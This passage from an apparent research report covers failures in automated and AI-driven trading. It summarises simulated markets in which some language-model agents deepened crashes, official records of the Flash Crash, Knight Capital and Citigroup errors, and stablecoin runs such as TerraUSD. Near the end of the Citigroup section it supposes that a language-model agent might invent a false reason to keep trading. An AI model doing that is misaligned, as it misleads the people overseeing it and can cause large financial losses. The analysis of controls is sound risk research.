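The sharpest conflict is between the results from the two simulated markets. Ross and colleagues found that more language-model agents brought the price closer to the true value, while Wang and Saxena found that some agents drove it further away. The most likely explanation is that Ross and colleagues' agents had an estimate of the asset's value to trade toward, while Wang and Saxena's had little information when prices fell beyond past prices and their own losses. Ross and colleagues' results support this, because changing the commentary alone made helpful agents harmful. However, the two markets also differed in their models and trading rules. A direct test would give Wang and Saxena's agents an estimate of value and change nothing else.

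Differences in the agents' information also help explain why Hansen and Lee found little herding while the simulated markets had mass selling. Hansen and Lee's agents received separate private signals, so those that trusted their own information often made different trades. In the simulated markets, the agents read the same news or watched the same price, so they could all sell without following one another.

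Results also depend heavily on the choice of model. Wang and Saxena put Luna and DeepSeek in identical situations, and only DeepSeek deepened the crash. The fund game used a single model for all its language-model investors, so its results may not hold for other models.

Prompts can matter as much. Luna stopped being harmless when Wang and Saxena assigned the agents five different investor personalities. One in five agents became a momentum trader, which sells when prices fall, and the larger program's effect grew from 9.2% to 12.7%. In the fund game, agents redeemed less when the wording did not mention investments, even though the payoffs were the same.

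Market depth mostly determines how much damage a given amount of selling does. Wang and Saxena varied depth and several other settings for the larger selling program.

| Setting | Fall without agents | Fall with 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Main setting, DeepSeek | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| Half as many value traders | 18.4% | 31.6% |
| Twice as many value traders | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Agents use three different models | 9.2% | 12.8% |
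| Agents decide at different intervals | 9.2% | 13.3% |

Doubling the number of value traders cut the agents' contribution to the fall from about eight percentage points to four. Mixing the models had a similar effect, mainly because a third of the agents then used Luna and did not sell. The main setting resembles a thinly traded stock, in which 400 small investors hold $12 million of shares.

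## Failures of automated trading in stock and futures markets

Three failures of automated trading have especially detailed official records: the 2010 Flash Crash, a 2012 software failure at the American broker Knight Capital, and a 2022 order at Citigroup's London office more than 7,000 times the size the trader intended. All three involved rule-based algorithms, and AI is not known to have played a role in any of them.

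| | Flash Crash | Knight Capital | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 6, 2010 | August 1, 2012 | May 2, 2022 |
| Trigger | A $4.1 billion automated sale in a nervous market | A faulty software update | A number in the wrong field |
| Duration | 36 minutes | 45 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Loss | Spread over many investors | Over $460 million | $48 million |
| Turning point | An automatic five-second pause | Knight stopped sending orders | The trader cancelled the order |

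### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

The crash of May 6, 2010 began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), released a joint report on the crash on September 30, 2010 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) quote the report's main findings and analyze E-mini trades using records that identify the account behind each trade.

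At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-minis to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went.

This rule treats heavy trading as a sign of plenty of buyers. On May 6, much of the trading came from high-frequency traders, firms whose very fast programs buy and sell all day but hold few contracts at any moment. They bought some of the contracts and then passed them back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period, according to the joint report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The program responded to the extra volume by selling faster.

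A simplified model shows how strong this feedback can be. Suppose other investors trade *v* contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *h* times before it reaches someone who keeps it. Total volume per minute, *V*, then settles at

*V* = *v* / (1 − 0.09*h*)

Volume is 10% higher than without the program if *h* is 1, 82% higher if *h* is 5, and ten times as high if *h* is 10. The program's own sales grow in proportion to volume.

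Kirilenko and colleagues found that volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, or roughly 2,600 a minute. At an eighth of that rate, selling all 75,000 would have taken about four hours instead of about 20 minutes. The joint report notes that the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using a mix of manual trading and programs that accounted for price and time as well as volume.

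By 2:45:28, the order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day. Those orders were worth about $57 million, and the program alone could have filled them in about 24 seconds at its average pace.

At that moment, the futures exchange's computers automatically stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, during which traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The E-mini had fallen 5.1% since 2:32, and over the next 23 minutes it rose 6.4%. The program sold more than half of its contracts after the pause, while the price was recovering, so its sales can explain the crash only in combination with the shortage of buyers.

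The pause did not apply to shares, where some of the worst prices came later. Arbitrageurs had already spread the selling from futures to shares by buying cheap E-minis and selling shares or index funds. Many market makers' programs had stopped automatically because prices were moving so fast, and some of the remaining bids were placeholders as low as one cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from the securities' 2:40 prices. Many of these trades came from ordinary investors' orders, including stop-loss orders.

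The exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator later cancelled those trades. This human override helped only people whose prices were far enough from the earlier price, so an investor who had sold at 59% below it bore the loss.

### The dispute over causes

CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, concluded that "there was no one culprit" and cited bad economic news from Europe, shrinking liquidity and the large sale. James Angel, a finance professor, put more weight on a single cause, telling the Los Angeles Times (2010) that the crash was "a case of sloppy order execution". CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, testified to the US Senate that its markets had functioned properly. It had a commercial interest in saying so, although futures did recover before many shares.

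The role of high-frequency traders is the best-studied part of the dispute. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by competing with slower sellers for the remaining buyers. Suppose buy orders for only 100 contracts remain at the best bid and more sellers are coming. A fast trader sells 100 contracts to those buyers, and the price drops by the minimum step, which is $12.50 per contract. The trader makes $1,250 if it can buy the contracts back one step lower. A slower market maker who posted the bid now holds contracts that have lost value, and has a reason to offer less next time.

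In a later version of the paper, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. If so, their programs could have worsened the crash without malfunctioning. Trading that slightly speeds up price changes on a calm day can worsen a crash when most orders are sales.

In *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle argues that high-frequency traders held too few contracts to have caused or prevented the crash. According to the joint report, they accumulated about 3,300 contracts early on, equal to only 4% of the fund company's sale, and then sold about 2,000 of them within three minutes. Kyle thinks they mattered because their rapid trading with one another raised the volume that the selling program followed.

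In 2015, US authorities identified another contributor, Navinder Sarao, a trader based near London. They charged him with placing large E-mini sell orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. This practice, legally called spoofing, can frighten buyers away. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016, but the plea did not settle how far he had moved the price. Analysts have also blamed delayed price reports, currency movements and a large options purchase.

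Most of these explanations are compatible. The fund company's program accounts for the amount of selling, the thin order book for the size of the fall, and high-frequency trading for some of its speed. How much each contributed is harder to determine because nobody can rerun the day without one of them. The joint report's account is based partly on an early version of Kirilenko and colleagues' analysis, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. After Kirilenko and colleagues published their first results, the CFTC closed academic access to the data, so they could not estimate the costs that fast traders impose on market makers.

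### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces Knight's loss to software the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router, a rule-based algorithm, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It contained a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the share counter to another part of the software without checking whether Power Peg still worked.

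In July 2012, Knight replaced Power Peg with new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the code, and nobody checked the work. On that server, the flag still started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, so if a customer wanted 500 shares, the server would buy 500 and then keep buying.

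| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | An internal system began sending staff emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opened and the eighth server began sending orders without limit. Senior staff saw large positions building up in an internal account. |
| Next 45 minutes | Staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg there too. |
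| About 10:15 a.m. | Knight stopped sending the orders. |

Removing the recent update restored the fault on every server, although this is a normal response to a software failure and usually restores a working version. The staff had no written procedure for such an incident and no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

The 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion. By the time it had closed these positions, it had lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute the fault lasted.

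The 97 emails were not designed as alerts, and staff did not generally read such messages. The main monitoring screen showed positions but not their limits, so the person watching had to know the limits from memory, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account in which the shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded it, and Knight's unwanted positions came to more than 3,000 times that amount.

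In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume during the 45 minutes, and prices moved by more than 10%. The market as a whole did not crash, probably because Knight's purchases and sales differed by only about $350 million.

The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the US market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to exchanges. Knight's trading loss, nearly 40 times the fine, gave other firms a much stronger reason to check their software.

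### Citigroup, May 2, 2022

A Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion.

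The trader checked the total in a field that normally multiplies the number of units by the index price. A data feed was down, so the field used a price of −1 and showed −58,000,000. The trader was expecting 58 million and continued.

A window then opened with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode most of them with one click. The warning about the basket's total value would not have helped much, because it only stated that the system could not calculate the total. The trader then clicked "OK" in a final confirmation window that showed the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion.

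| What happened to the orders | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Fixed limits cancelled some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected others because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended others after they had started to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| The trader cancelled the rest | 42 | $24.6 billion |

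Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. This was 0.3% of the basket, but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. It was a British public holiday, and an index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The FCA writes only that the fall "coincided" with the error, but the timing makes the sale the most likely cause. Citigroup traded much less than Knight had, but all of its orders were sales.

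Citigroup's selling algorithm prevented a larger fall by spreading its orders over the rest of the day, in proportion to the usual share of trading at each time. The program in the Flash Crash followed actual volume, so its own sales could make it sell faster. Citigroup's algorithm had no such feedback, which gave people time to notice the mistake.

The staff responsible for monitoring did not catch the problem before the trader cancelled the order. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Staff at that desk saw the market falling, and they called other trading desks and read the news to find out why. A separate monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the cancellation, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

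The trader found the error by chance at 9:07 a.m., while checking whether a colleague had recorded the client's trade. The screen showed that the desk was $800 million short and the figure was growing quickly. Cancelling the order took several attempts, the last of which worked at 9:10:30, almost 14 minutes after the selling began.

The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. Both fines included a 30% discount for settling.

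### What reviews of the controls missed

Citigroup and Knight each lacked a safeguard that they already used elsewhere in the firm. From 2013, Citigroup's New York desk had a fixed limit on the total value of a basket, which was $4 billion by the time of the error. Such a limit would have cancelled the entire basket, but the London desk had none. One of Knight's trading groups automatically shut down strategies that lost too much money, but the router had no such control.

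Reviews had not fixed these gaps. SEC investigators found that Knight's compliance review had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. The reviewers did not ask what would happen if the router malfunctioned. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), Citigroup's internal auditors examined the trading desk's business in 2018 and tested 19 controls. They found that all 19 operated effectively but four had design faults, and they rated overall effectiveness at 79%. Such a score weights every control equally, so it can hide the absence of the most important one.

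Citigroup also tested its systems one at a time. It did not follow a trade from the entry screen through the selling algorithm to an exchange, so its tests could miss gaps between systems. The PRA had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls. Citigroup had fixed most of the problems its own auditors and compliance staff had found, but not the one that allowed the 2022 error.

Limits can also become outdated. One of Citigroup's controls suspended an order if the share's price moved too far after the order arrived. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and nobody reviewed it for more than two years. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders. Citigroup restored the 5% threshold within days and later added a $4 billion limit on baskets in London. That limit is almost 70 times what the trader meant to sell, so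 it would stop only very large errors.

### No official case of an AI agent disrupting a market

As of early December 2026, no regulator or exchange is known to have officially attributed a disruption of a stock or futures market to an AI agent. The absence of such findings fits the survey evidence that few firms let agents trade without human approval. It is weaker evidence that agents are safe, partly because investigations are slow. The joint report on the Flash Crash took almost five months, the SEC's order on Knight more than 14 months, and the British notices on Citigroup two years. If an agent had disrupted a market in the summer of 2026, the official explanation might not appear until 2028.

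Investigators may also struggle to recognize an agent's trades. The E-mini records identified the account behind each trade, but investigators cannot tell from an account number whether a person, a rule-based algorithm or a language model made the decision. They would need the firm's or broker's own records.

Official records are most useful for learning how a failure happened, since investigators can demand software, emails and trading data that outsiders never see. They are a poor guide to how often failures happen, because regulators mainly publish cases that caused serious harm or broke rules. Smaller incidents often come to light only because of a larger one. For example, the SEC's order on Knight's 2012 failure also describes a loss of nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, after a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes. The PRA's notice on Citigroup's 2022 error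 includes a $2.7 million loss from 2018, when the firm bought two million shares for a client without making the matching sale. Nobody knows how many similar incidents firms have kept private, or how many errors their controls have stopped.

Enforcement records also focus on the controls a firm lacked, because the regulator has to prove that the firm broke a rule. The SEC argues that a second technician could have prevented Knight's loss by checking the update. This is probably true, but it is easier to see in hindsight, and a second technician might have made the same mistake.

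None of the three cases shows how a learning algorithm or language-model agent would have acted. Knight's router repeated the same instruction millions of times, so investigators could trace the failure to one server. A language-model agent might have detected that it had already bought the customer's shares, or it might have generated a false reason to continue. It could also act differently if investigators gave it the same orders again.

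The cases are more informative about controls outside the trading program. A fixed limit on the value of a basket would have cancelled Citigroup's order whether a person or a program had entered it. Human approval is less reliable, although many firms depend on it to control their AI agents. Citigroup's trader had to approve the sale and did so after seeing the correct total of $196 billion.

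## Failures of stablecoin pegs

Blockchains publicly record every transfer between accounts, so outside researchers can follow a stablecoin run in more detail than most stock market crashes. But the accounts carry no names, and trades inside a crypto exchange do not appear on the blockchain. The main failures between 2020 and 2025 involved TerraUSD, IRON, Dai, USD Coin and USDe. Fixed code and human decisions explain them fairly well, and no official investigation is known to have blamed an AI agent.

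### How TerraUSD grew

Terraform Labs, a company that Do Kwon and Daniel Shin founded in 2018, built the Terra blockchain and the swap between TerraUSD and its backing token, LUNA. TerraUSD's main attraction was the interest it earned on Anchor, a lending program on the same blockchain. Anchor paid depositors about 19.5% a year, while the main lending programs on Ethereum paid 2–3% on other stablecoins in early 2022, according to *Anatomy of a Run* by Liu, Makarov and Schoar. Just before the crash, Anchor held about 12 billion of the 18.5 billion TerraUSD in existence.

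Anchor's borrowers did not pay enough to cover this interest. Liu and colleagues calculate that borrowing from Anchor, after subsidies, always cost less than a deposit earned. People could therefore profit by borrowing from Anchor and depositing the money back, and such loans made up 20% to 60% of the total. Terraform and its foundation, the Luna Foundation Guard, added $71 million to Anchor's reserve in July 2021 and another $510 million in February 2022, both times by creating new TerraUSD from LUNA. By April 2022 the subsidy had reached $6 million a day, enough to use up $510 million in 85 days.

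In March 2022, holders of Anchor's token voted to let the deposit rate fall by at most 1.5 percentage points a month, starting in May. At that pace, a cut from 19.5% to 3% would have taken 11 months. Only these token holders could vote on the rate, and they earned more when deposits grew, while LUNA holders bore much of the resulting risk.

Terraform also made most of the swaps that arbitrageurs were supposed to make. Twenty-six accounts made 90% of the swaps from LUNA into TerraUSD, and Terraform controlled nearly all of those accounts. In November 2021, after a vote on Kwon's proposals, swaps of LUNA from a community fund raised the supply of TerraUSD from 2.5 billion to 6.5 billion coins. TerraUSD's growth therefore reflected the company's decisions at least as much as the swap formula.

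### The run of May 2022

LUNA peaked at $119 in early April and then fell along with other crypto tokens. Fewer people opened Anchor deposits that month and more closed them. By May 7, LUNA's total market value was only about $4 billion higher than TerraUSD's. Two large accounts, which Liu and colleagues call wallets A and B, began to leave that day.

| Time on May 7 (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
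| About 5:00 | Wallet A withdrew 45 million TerraUSD from Anchor and sent it to Binance, a large crypto exchange |
| About 12:00 | Wallet B withdrew 175 million and moved it to Ethereum, but did not sell |
| 17:00–21:30 | Wallet A sent more to Binance in batches |
| 21:44 | Terraform removed 150 million from a trading pool on Curve, a blockchain exchange, as part of a planned move to a new pool |
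| 21:48 | Wallet A withdrew another 85 million and sold it on Curve in a single trade, leaving TerraUSD 0.8% below its peg |
| Soon afterward | Wallet B sold 150 million and other large holders sold too, widening the discount to 2.5% |
| Rest of the day | Terraform's trading bots bought TerraUSD and narrowed the discount to 0.5% |

Over the next two days, Terraform and the Luna Foundation Guard tried to hold the price near $1. An audit cited by Liu and colleagues found that the two organizations spent about $2.5 billion on TerraUSD and LUNA, almost all of it from 80,071 bitcoins. *Emergency Management and Recovery of Luna Classic* (2022) estimates the bitcoin defense at more than $3 billion. Both figures could describe the same reserve, because bitcoin's price was falling. Traders could see that either amount was small compared with the 12 billion coins in Anchor.

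Late on May 9, the total value of LUNA fell to that of TerraUSD. Withdrawals from Anchor accelerated, and TerraUSD dropped to 75 cents. By the end of May 13, it was below 20 cents and fewer than 2 billion coins remained in Anchor.

Swap limits and fees discouraged most Anchor depositors from exchanging their TerraUSD for LUNA. At most 700 million of the 12 billion coins in Anchor left that way. Depositors mostly sold on exchanges, where arbitrageurs could buy TerraUSD cheaply and swap it for LUNA. The two largest users of the swap were smart contracts trading on small price differences. The third largest was Alameda Research, a trading firm closely linked to the exchange FTX, where it could sell LUNA more easily than its competitors could.

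In total, users swapped 7.42 billion TerraUSD, about 40% of the supply. Between May 11 and May 13, the supply of LUNA rose from less than 1 billion to 5.89 trillion tokens, and its price fell to about $0.000001. At that price, a contract that paid a full dollar would create a million LUNA for each TerraUSD, and all the LUNA together was worth about $6 million.

Each LUNA also carried a vote on how to run the blockchain, so control of Terra became very cheap as LUNA's price fell. Terraform swapped some of its own TerraUSD for LUNA to keep its voting power. On May 12, after LUNA had lost more than 99% of its value, the operators of the blockchain's computers halted the chain to stop an attacker from buying control. They restarted it, halted it again for several hours, and switched off the swap on May 13.

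The collapse also spread to firms that had lent to or invested in Terra and other crypto businesses. Liu and colleagues link it to the failures of Celsius, a crypto lender, and Three Arrows, an investment fund, and in part to the fall of FTX later that year.

### Who left first and who lost

Large depositors left earlier and lost a much smaller share of their money.

| Anchor deposit before the run, in TerraUSD | Accounts | Total deposits | Average loss |
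|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 million | 109 | 5 billion | 26% |
| 1 million to 10 million | 1,230 | 3 billion | 32% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 63,360 | 236 million | 60% |
| Less than 1,000 | About 44,000 | Less than 50 million | 76% |

The largest depositors had withdrawn almost everything by the end of May 12, while those with 1,000 to 10,000 coins still had about half their deposits in Anchor. The smallest depositors kept adding money until May 10, perhaps because they hoped to buy cheaply before a recovery. Large depositors still probably lost the most in dollars, since a 26% loss on 5 billion coins is $1.3 billion, several times what all the accounts in the bottom two rows held.

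Among depositors of similar size, those who had used several exchanges or moved tokens between blockchains lost less. The data cannot show whether this experience helped them get out or whether experienced depositors simply watched the market more closely. Anyone could see the early withdrawals on the blockchain, but some depositors lacked the time or knowledge to interpret them. Liu and colleagues conclude that public records sped up the run, because large holders could watch one another withdraw. In the run model described earlier, each visible withdrawal acts as a public signal.

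### Attack or run?

Some people blamed the collapse on a deliberate attack, like the attacks on currency pegs described earlier. The best evidence for this is that Wallet A sold 85 million TerraUSD four minutes after Terraform had withdrawn 150 million from the same pool, which might suggest an attempt to exploit a weakened pool. But Terraform's withdrawal slightly raised TerraUSD's price and left the pool with as many of the other stablecoins as before, so sellers of TerraUSD had just as much to withdraw.

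Wallet B's behavior also looks more like caution than a coordinated attack. Its owner prepared to sell at noon but waited almost ten hours, until others had sold and the price had dropped. In the meantime, other large accounts had started leaving Anchor, and depositors had been growing more cautious for weeks. Liu and colleagues therefore consider manipulation by a single party unlikely. Blockchain records cannot rule out an attack, because they don't show messages between traders or bets against TerraUSD on private exchanges.

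The courts have yet to settle a related accusation. The court-appointed administrator winding down Terraform has sued the trading firm Jane Street, accusing it of using inside information to exit hours before the collapse (Bloomberg Law, *Jane Street Sued for Insider Trading by Terraform Administrator*, 2026). Liu and colleagues note an online allegation that wallet A belonged to Jane Street and wallet B to Celsius. In April 2026, Jane Street denied insider trading and market manipulation and asked the judge to dismiss the case (Bloomberg Law, *Jane Street Seeks Dismissal of Terraform Insider-Trading Suit*, 2026).

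Even if the accusation is true, it does not explain why TerraUSD was so fragile. The two wallets sold 235 million coins on Curve, or 1.3% of the supply. The defenders spent roughly ten times as much and still failed, because holders of billions of other coins also wanted to sell. The two wallets' sales may explain why the run started on May 7, but an issuer with full dollar reserves could have redeemed that many coins without difficulty.

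### The hidden rescue of May 2021

TerraUSD had already lost its peg a year earlier. In May 2021, China announced a crackdown on cryptocurrencies, LUNA fell from $16 to $4, and TerraUSD dropped below 92 cents. It recovered within days, and Kwon claimed that the swap mechanism had restored the peg on its own.

The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, says in *Crypto-Enabled Fraudster Sentenced For Orchestrating $40 Billion Fraud* that this was a lie, because Kwon had arranged for a trading firm to buy large amounts of TerraUSD after the mechanism failed. The SEC's *In the Matter of Tai Mo Shan Limited* (2024) identifies the buyer as a subsidiary of Jump Crypto. Terraform and the subsidiary made a verbal agreement on May 23, and the subsidiary bought more than $20 million of TerraUSD from that day on. In return, Terraform released LUNA to the subsidiary at far below the market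 price, which eventually earned the subsidiary about $73 million.

The SEC found that the subsidiary had negligently misled investors about the mechanism and had also sold LUNA without the required registration. The subsidiary settled for about $123 million without admitting or denying the findings. The size of the rescue is less certain. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier SEC lawsuit alleging that Jump bought a net 62 million TerraUSD. They also found four accounts that bought a combined 135 million on Curve, but they do not name the owners. Terraform itself made nearly all the swaps into LUNA during the episode and presumably kept the tokens, which avoided further selling.

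The rescue made the later failure more costly. Investors took the recovery as evidence that the mechanism worked, and by May 2022 the market for TerraUSD was about nine times larger. Older accounts lost more in the 2022 run than newer ones of similar size, possibly because their owners had watched the coin recover in 2021 and expected it to do so again. Unlike with an announced rescue, investors also cannot judge whether a secret rescuer has enough money to step in again.

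In 2024, a New York jury found Terraform and Kwon liable for civil fraud, including misleading investors about the coin's stability. They later agreed to pay $4.47 billion and wind down the company (Fortune, 2025). Kwon pleaded guilty to criminal charges in August 2025, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison on December 11. Prosecutors had asked for 12 (Bloomberg Law, *Do Kwon Should Get 12 Years for ‘Colossal’ Crypto Fraud, US Says*, 2025). Investors are also suing Jump over its role, and a court has allowed most of their case to proceed (Law360, *Jump Trading Must Face Terraform Stablecoin Fraud Claims*).

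The U.S. Attorney's Office says investors lost more than $40 billion. The fraud helps explain how so much money came to depend on TerraUSD, but an honestly marketed coin with the same design could still have suffered a run.

### Iron Finance, June 2021

Iron Finance's stablecoin, IRON, had more outside backing than TerraUSD. Each coin had about 75 cents of USD Coin behind it, and a token called TITAN was supposed to supply the other 25 cents. On June 16, 2021, after TITAN's price had risen more than 600% in a week, a few large sales started a crash. TITAN fell from $60 to almost nothing within hours, and IRON fell below 75 cents.

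A delayed price feed worsened IRON's fall (Adams and Ibert, 2022, *Runs on Algorithmic Stablecoins*). The contract that created and redeemed IRON valued TITAN at its average price over the previous ten minutes. If that average was $40 but TITAN was trading at $20, the 25 cents' worth of TITAN required to create one IRON cost only 12.5 cents on the market. With the required 75 cents of USD Coin added, a trader could create an IRON for 87.5 cents and sell it for up to $1. Traders therefore created and sold more IRON while its price was already falling.

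Using the current price would have solved this problem, but a trader could then have briefly distorted the price with one large order. The contract could also raise the share of IRON's backing held in USD Coin, but only by 0.25 percentage points an hour, so going from 75% to 100% would have taken 100 hours.

Redemptions then failed. The contract had to pay each redeemer partly in TITAN and partly in USD Coin, and as TITAN's price approached zero, the number of TITAN tokens it owed became enormous. BeInCrypto reports that the contract then began rejecting redemptions, so holders could not collect even the USD Coin. According to The Defiant, the team disabled redemptions altogether and planned to reopen them the next day at 0.74 USD Coin per stablecoin.

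The largest accounts sold nearly all their IRON during the run, while small accounts bought more than they sold. Adams and Ibert also compared IRON with a version that ran the same code on another blockchain but used a different backing token. That token's price fell less abruptly, and the second version kept its peg. If people had simply lost trust in Iron Finance, both versions should have failed. The comparison also shows that a stablecoin with a serious design flaw can appear sound until there is a large enough shock.

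### Dai's failed auctions, March 2020

In March 2020, Dai had plenty of collateral but lacked bidders for it. When ether fell by more than 40% on March 12, many Dai loans dropped below their minimum collateral. MakerDAO, the organization behind Dai, relied on liquidation bots to bid in automated auctions for the ether backing these loans. So many people were trying to move money at once that Ethereum became congested and transaction fees soared. Bots that offered normal fees could not get their bids through, and others ran out of Dai to bid with.

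An auction could end if ten minutes passed without a higher bid. Some bidders paid the high fees, faced no competition, and won more than $8 million of ether by bidding zero.

Suppose a borrower owed 100 Dai against $145 of ether. In a working auction, bidders would take about $113 of ether, enough to cover the debt and a 13% penalty, and the borrower would get the remaining $32 back. If a bid of zero won, the borrower would get nothing back, and the 100 Dai would stay in circulation without collateral. Such bids left MakerDAO with a shortfall of more than $5 million, which it covered by creating and selling its voting token, MKR.

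The problem arose because the bots were absent. Something similar happens when market makers leave a stock exchange, except that the remaining bids there come from people or firms that chose a price. MakerDAO's auctions had no minimum price.

MakerDAO lengthened its auctions afterward and began accepting USD Coin as collateral within days. Liu and colleagues note that Dai often strayed from its peg until it relied on stablecoins backed by traditional assets. This collateral steadied Dai's price but exposed it to problems at Circle, which issues USD Coin, and at its banks.

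### USD Coin and Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday, March 10, 2023. At 10 p.m., Circle announced that $3.3 billion of USD Coin's reserves, about 8%, was still held there. Circle had suspended most redemptions for the weekend, and the coin fell as low as 86 cents. Even if Circle had lost all $3.3 billion, its other reserves would have covered about 92 cents per coin. People who sold at 86 cents were therefore accepting a lower price to get cash immediately, or feared that Circle had other problems.

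*In the Shadow of Bank Runs* (Du, Sonawane and Watsky, 2025) found that redemptions peaked before Circle's announcement, so some holders had probably guessed that Circle had money at the bank. The paper also explains that suspending redemptions did not stop the run because holders of a stablecoin can still sell it to one another, whereas depositors have to wait when a bank closes. Trading reached nearly $2 billion an hour on March 11.

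Many holders got out of USD Coin by swapping it for Dai. A MakerDAO contract, designed to hold Dai at $1, exchanged one USD Coin for one newly created Dai regardless of the market price. If USD Coin traded at 90 cents and Dai at 96, a trader could buy a USD Coin, swap it for a Dai and sell the Dai for a six-cent profit. These trades pulled Dai's price down with USD Coin's, although the loans that were Dai's original business still had more than enough collateral. The contract took in about a billion USD Coin on each of two days, close to its daily limit of 950 million.

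The trouble then spread through similar contracts. Traders bought Dai cheaply and swapped it one for one into two smaller stablecoins, USDP and GUSD. USDP fell to about 91 cents and GUSD to about 96, though neither had any direct exposure to Silicon Valley Bank. Traders withdrew more than 400 million USDP from the USDP contract, over half its total supply.

MakerDAO's voters tried to slow the outflow. On Saturday morning they took just over two hours to approve a 1% fee and a lower daily limit of 250 million. But MakerDAO's rules delayed such changes by 48 hours, so the new settings took effect only on Monday, when the worst was over.

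US authorities ended the run on Sunday evening by announcing they would protect all of the bank's depositors. USD Coin recovered sharply that night and returned to its peg on Monday, when Circle resumed redemptions. By Wednesday, Circle had redeemed $3.8 billion of coins and issued $0.8 billion of new ones.

USD Coin fared better than TerraUSD partly because of its design. Its remaining reserves kept their value as people redeemed, whereas redemptions of TerraUSD destroyed the value of LUNA. But USD Coin also benefited from a government rescue intended for bank depositors. Circle had promised to cover any shortfall, but its capital at the end of 2023 was only $0.34 billion, about a tenth of the amount at risk. Du and colleagues think that without the rescue, continued redemptions could have forced Circle to sell US government debt in a distressed market. Even with the rescue, Circle's cash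 in US banks fell from $11.5 billion to $3.7 billion during March.

### The liquidation cascade of October 10, 2025

*Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) identifies a surprise announcement of US tariffs on Chinese imports as the trigger for the largest wave of forced sales in crypto history. Within 24 hours, exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions that traders had opened with borrowed money. The traders' own losses were smaller, because this figure counts the full size of the positions.

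Most of the positions were perpetual futures, contracts that let traders bet on a token's price without an expiry date. Each contract has a winner and a loser. If the loser's collateral runs out before the exchange can close the position, an insurance fund pays the winner. If the fund is also empty, the exchange closes winning positions early, which is called auto-deleveraging. This protects the exchange but can hurt careful traders. Someone who owns ether and has offset the risk by betting that its price will fall may lose that protection while ether is still falling.

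*Autodeleveraging* (2025) describes October 10 as the largest use of this mechanism, with several exchanges using it at once. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) calculates from trading records that it closed about $2.05 billion of positions on one of them, Hyperliquid. Most of these closures happened in the five minutes after 21:16 UTC. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) dates the start of the cascade to less than half an hour earlier.

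USDe, a stablecoin from the company Ethena, fell to about 65 cents on Binance that evening but stayed close to $1 on Curve. Ethena backs USDe with crypto tokens and other stablecoins, and bets against the same tokens in the futures market. If it holds one ether and ether falls by $800, the bet gains about $800. This makes USDe different from an algorithmic stablecoin like TerraUSD. However, auto-deleveraging is a particular danger to USDe because an exchange could close the bets that protect its value.

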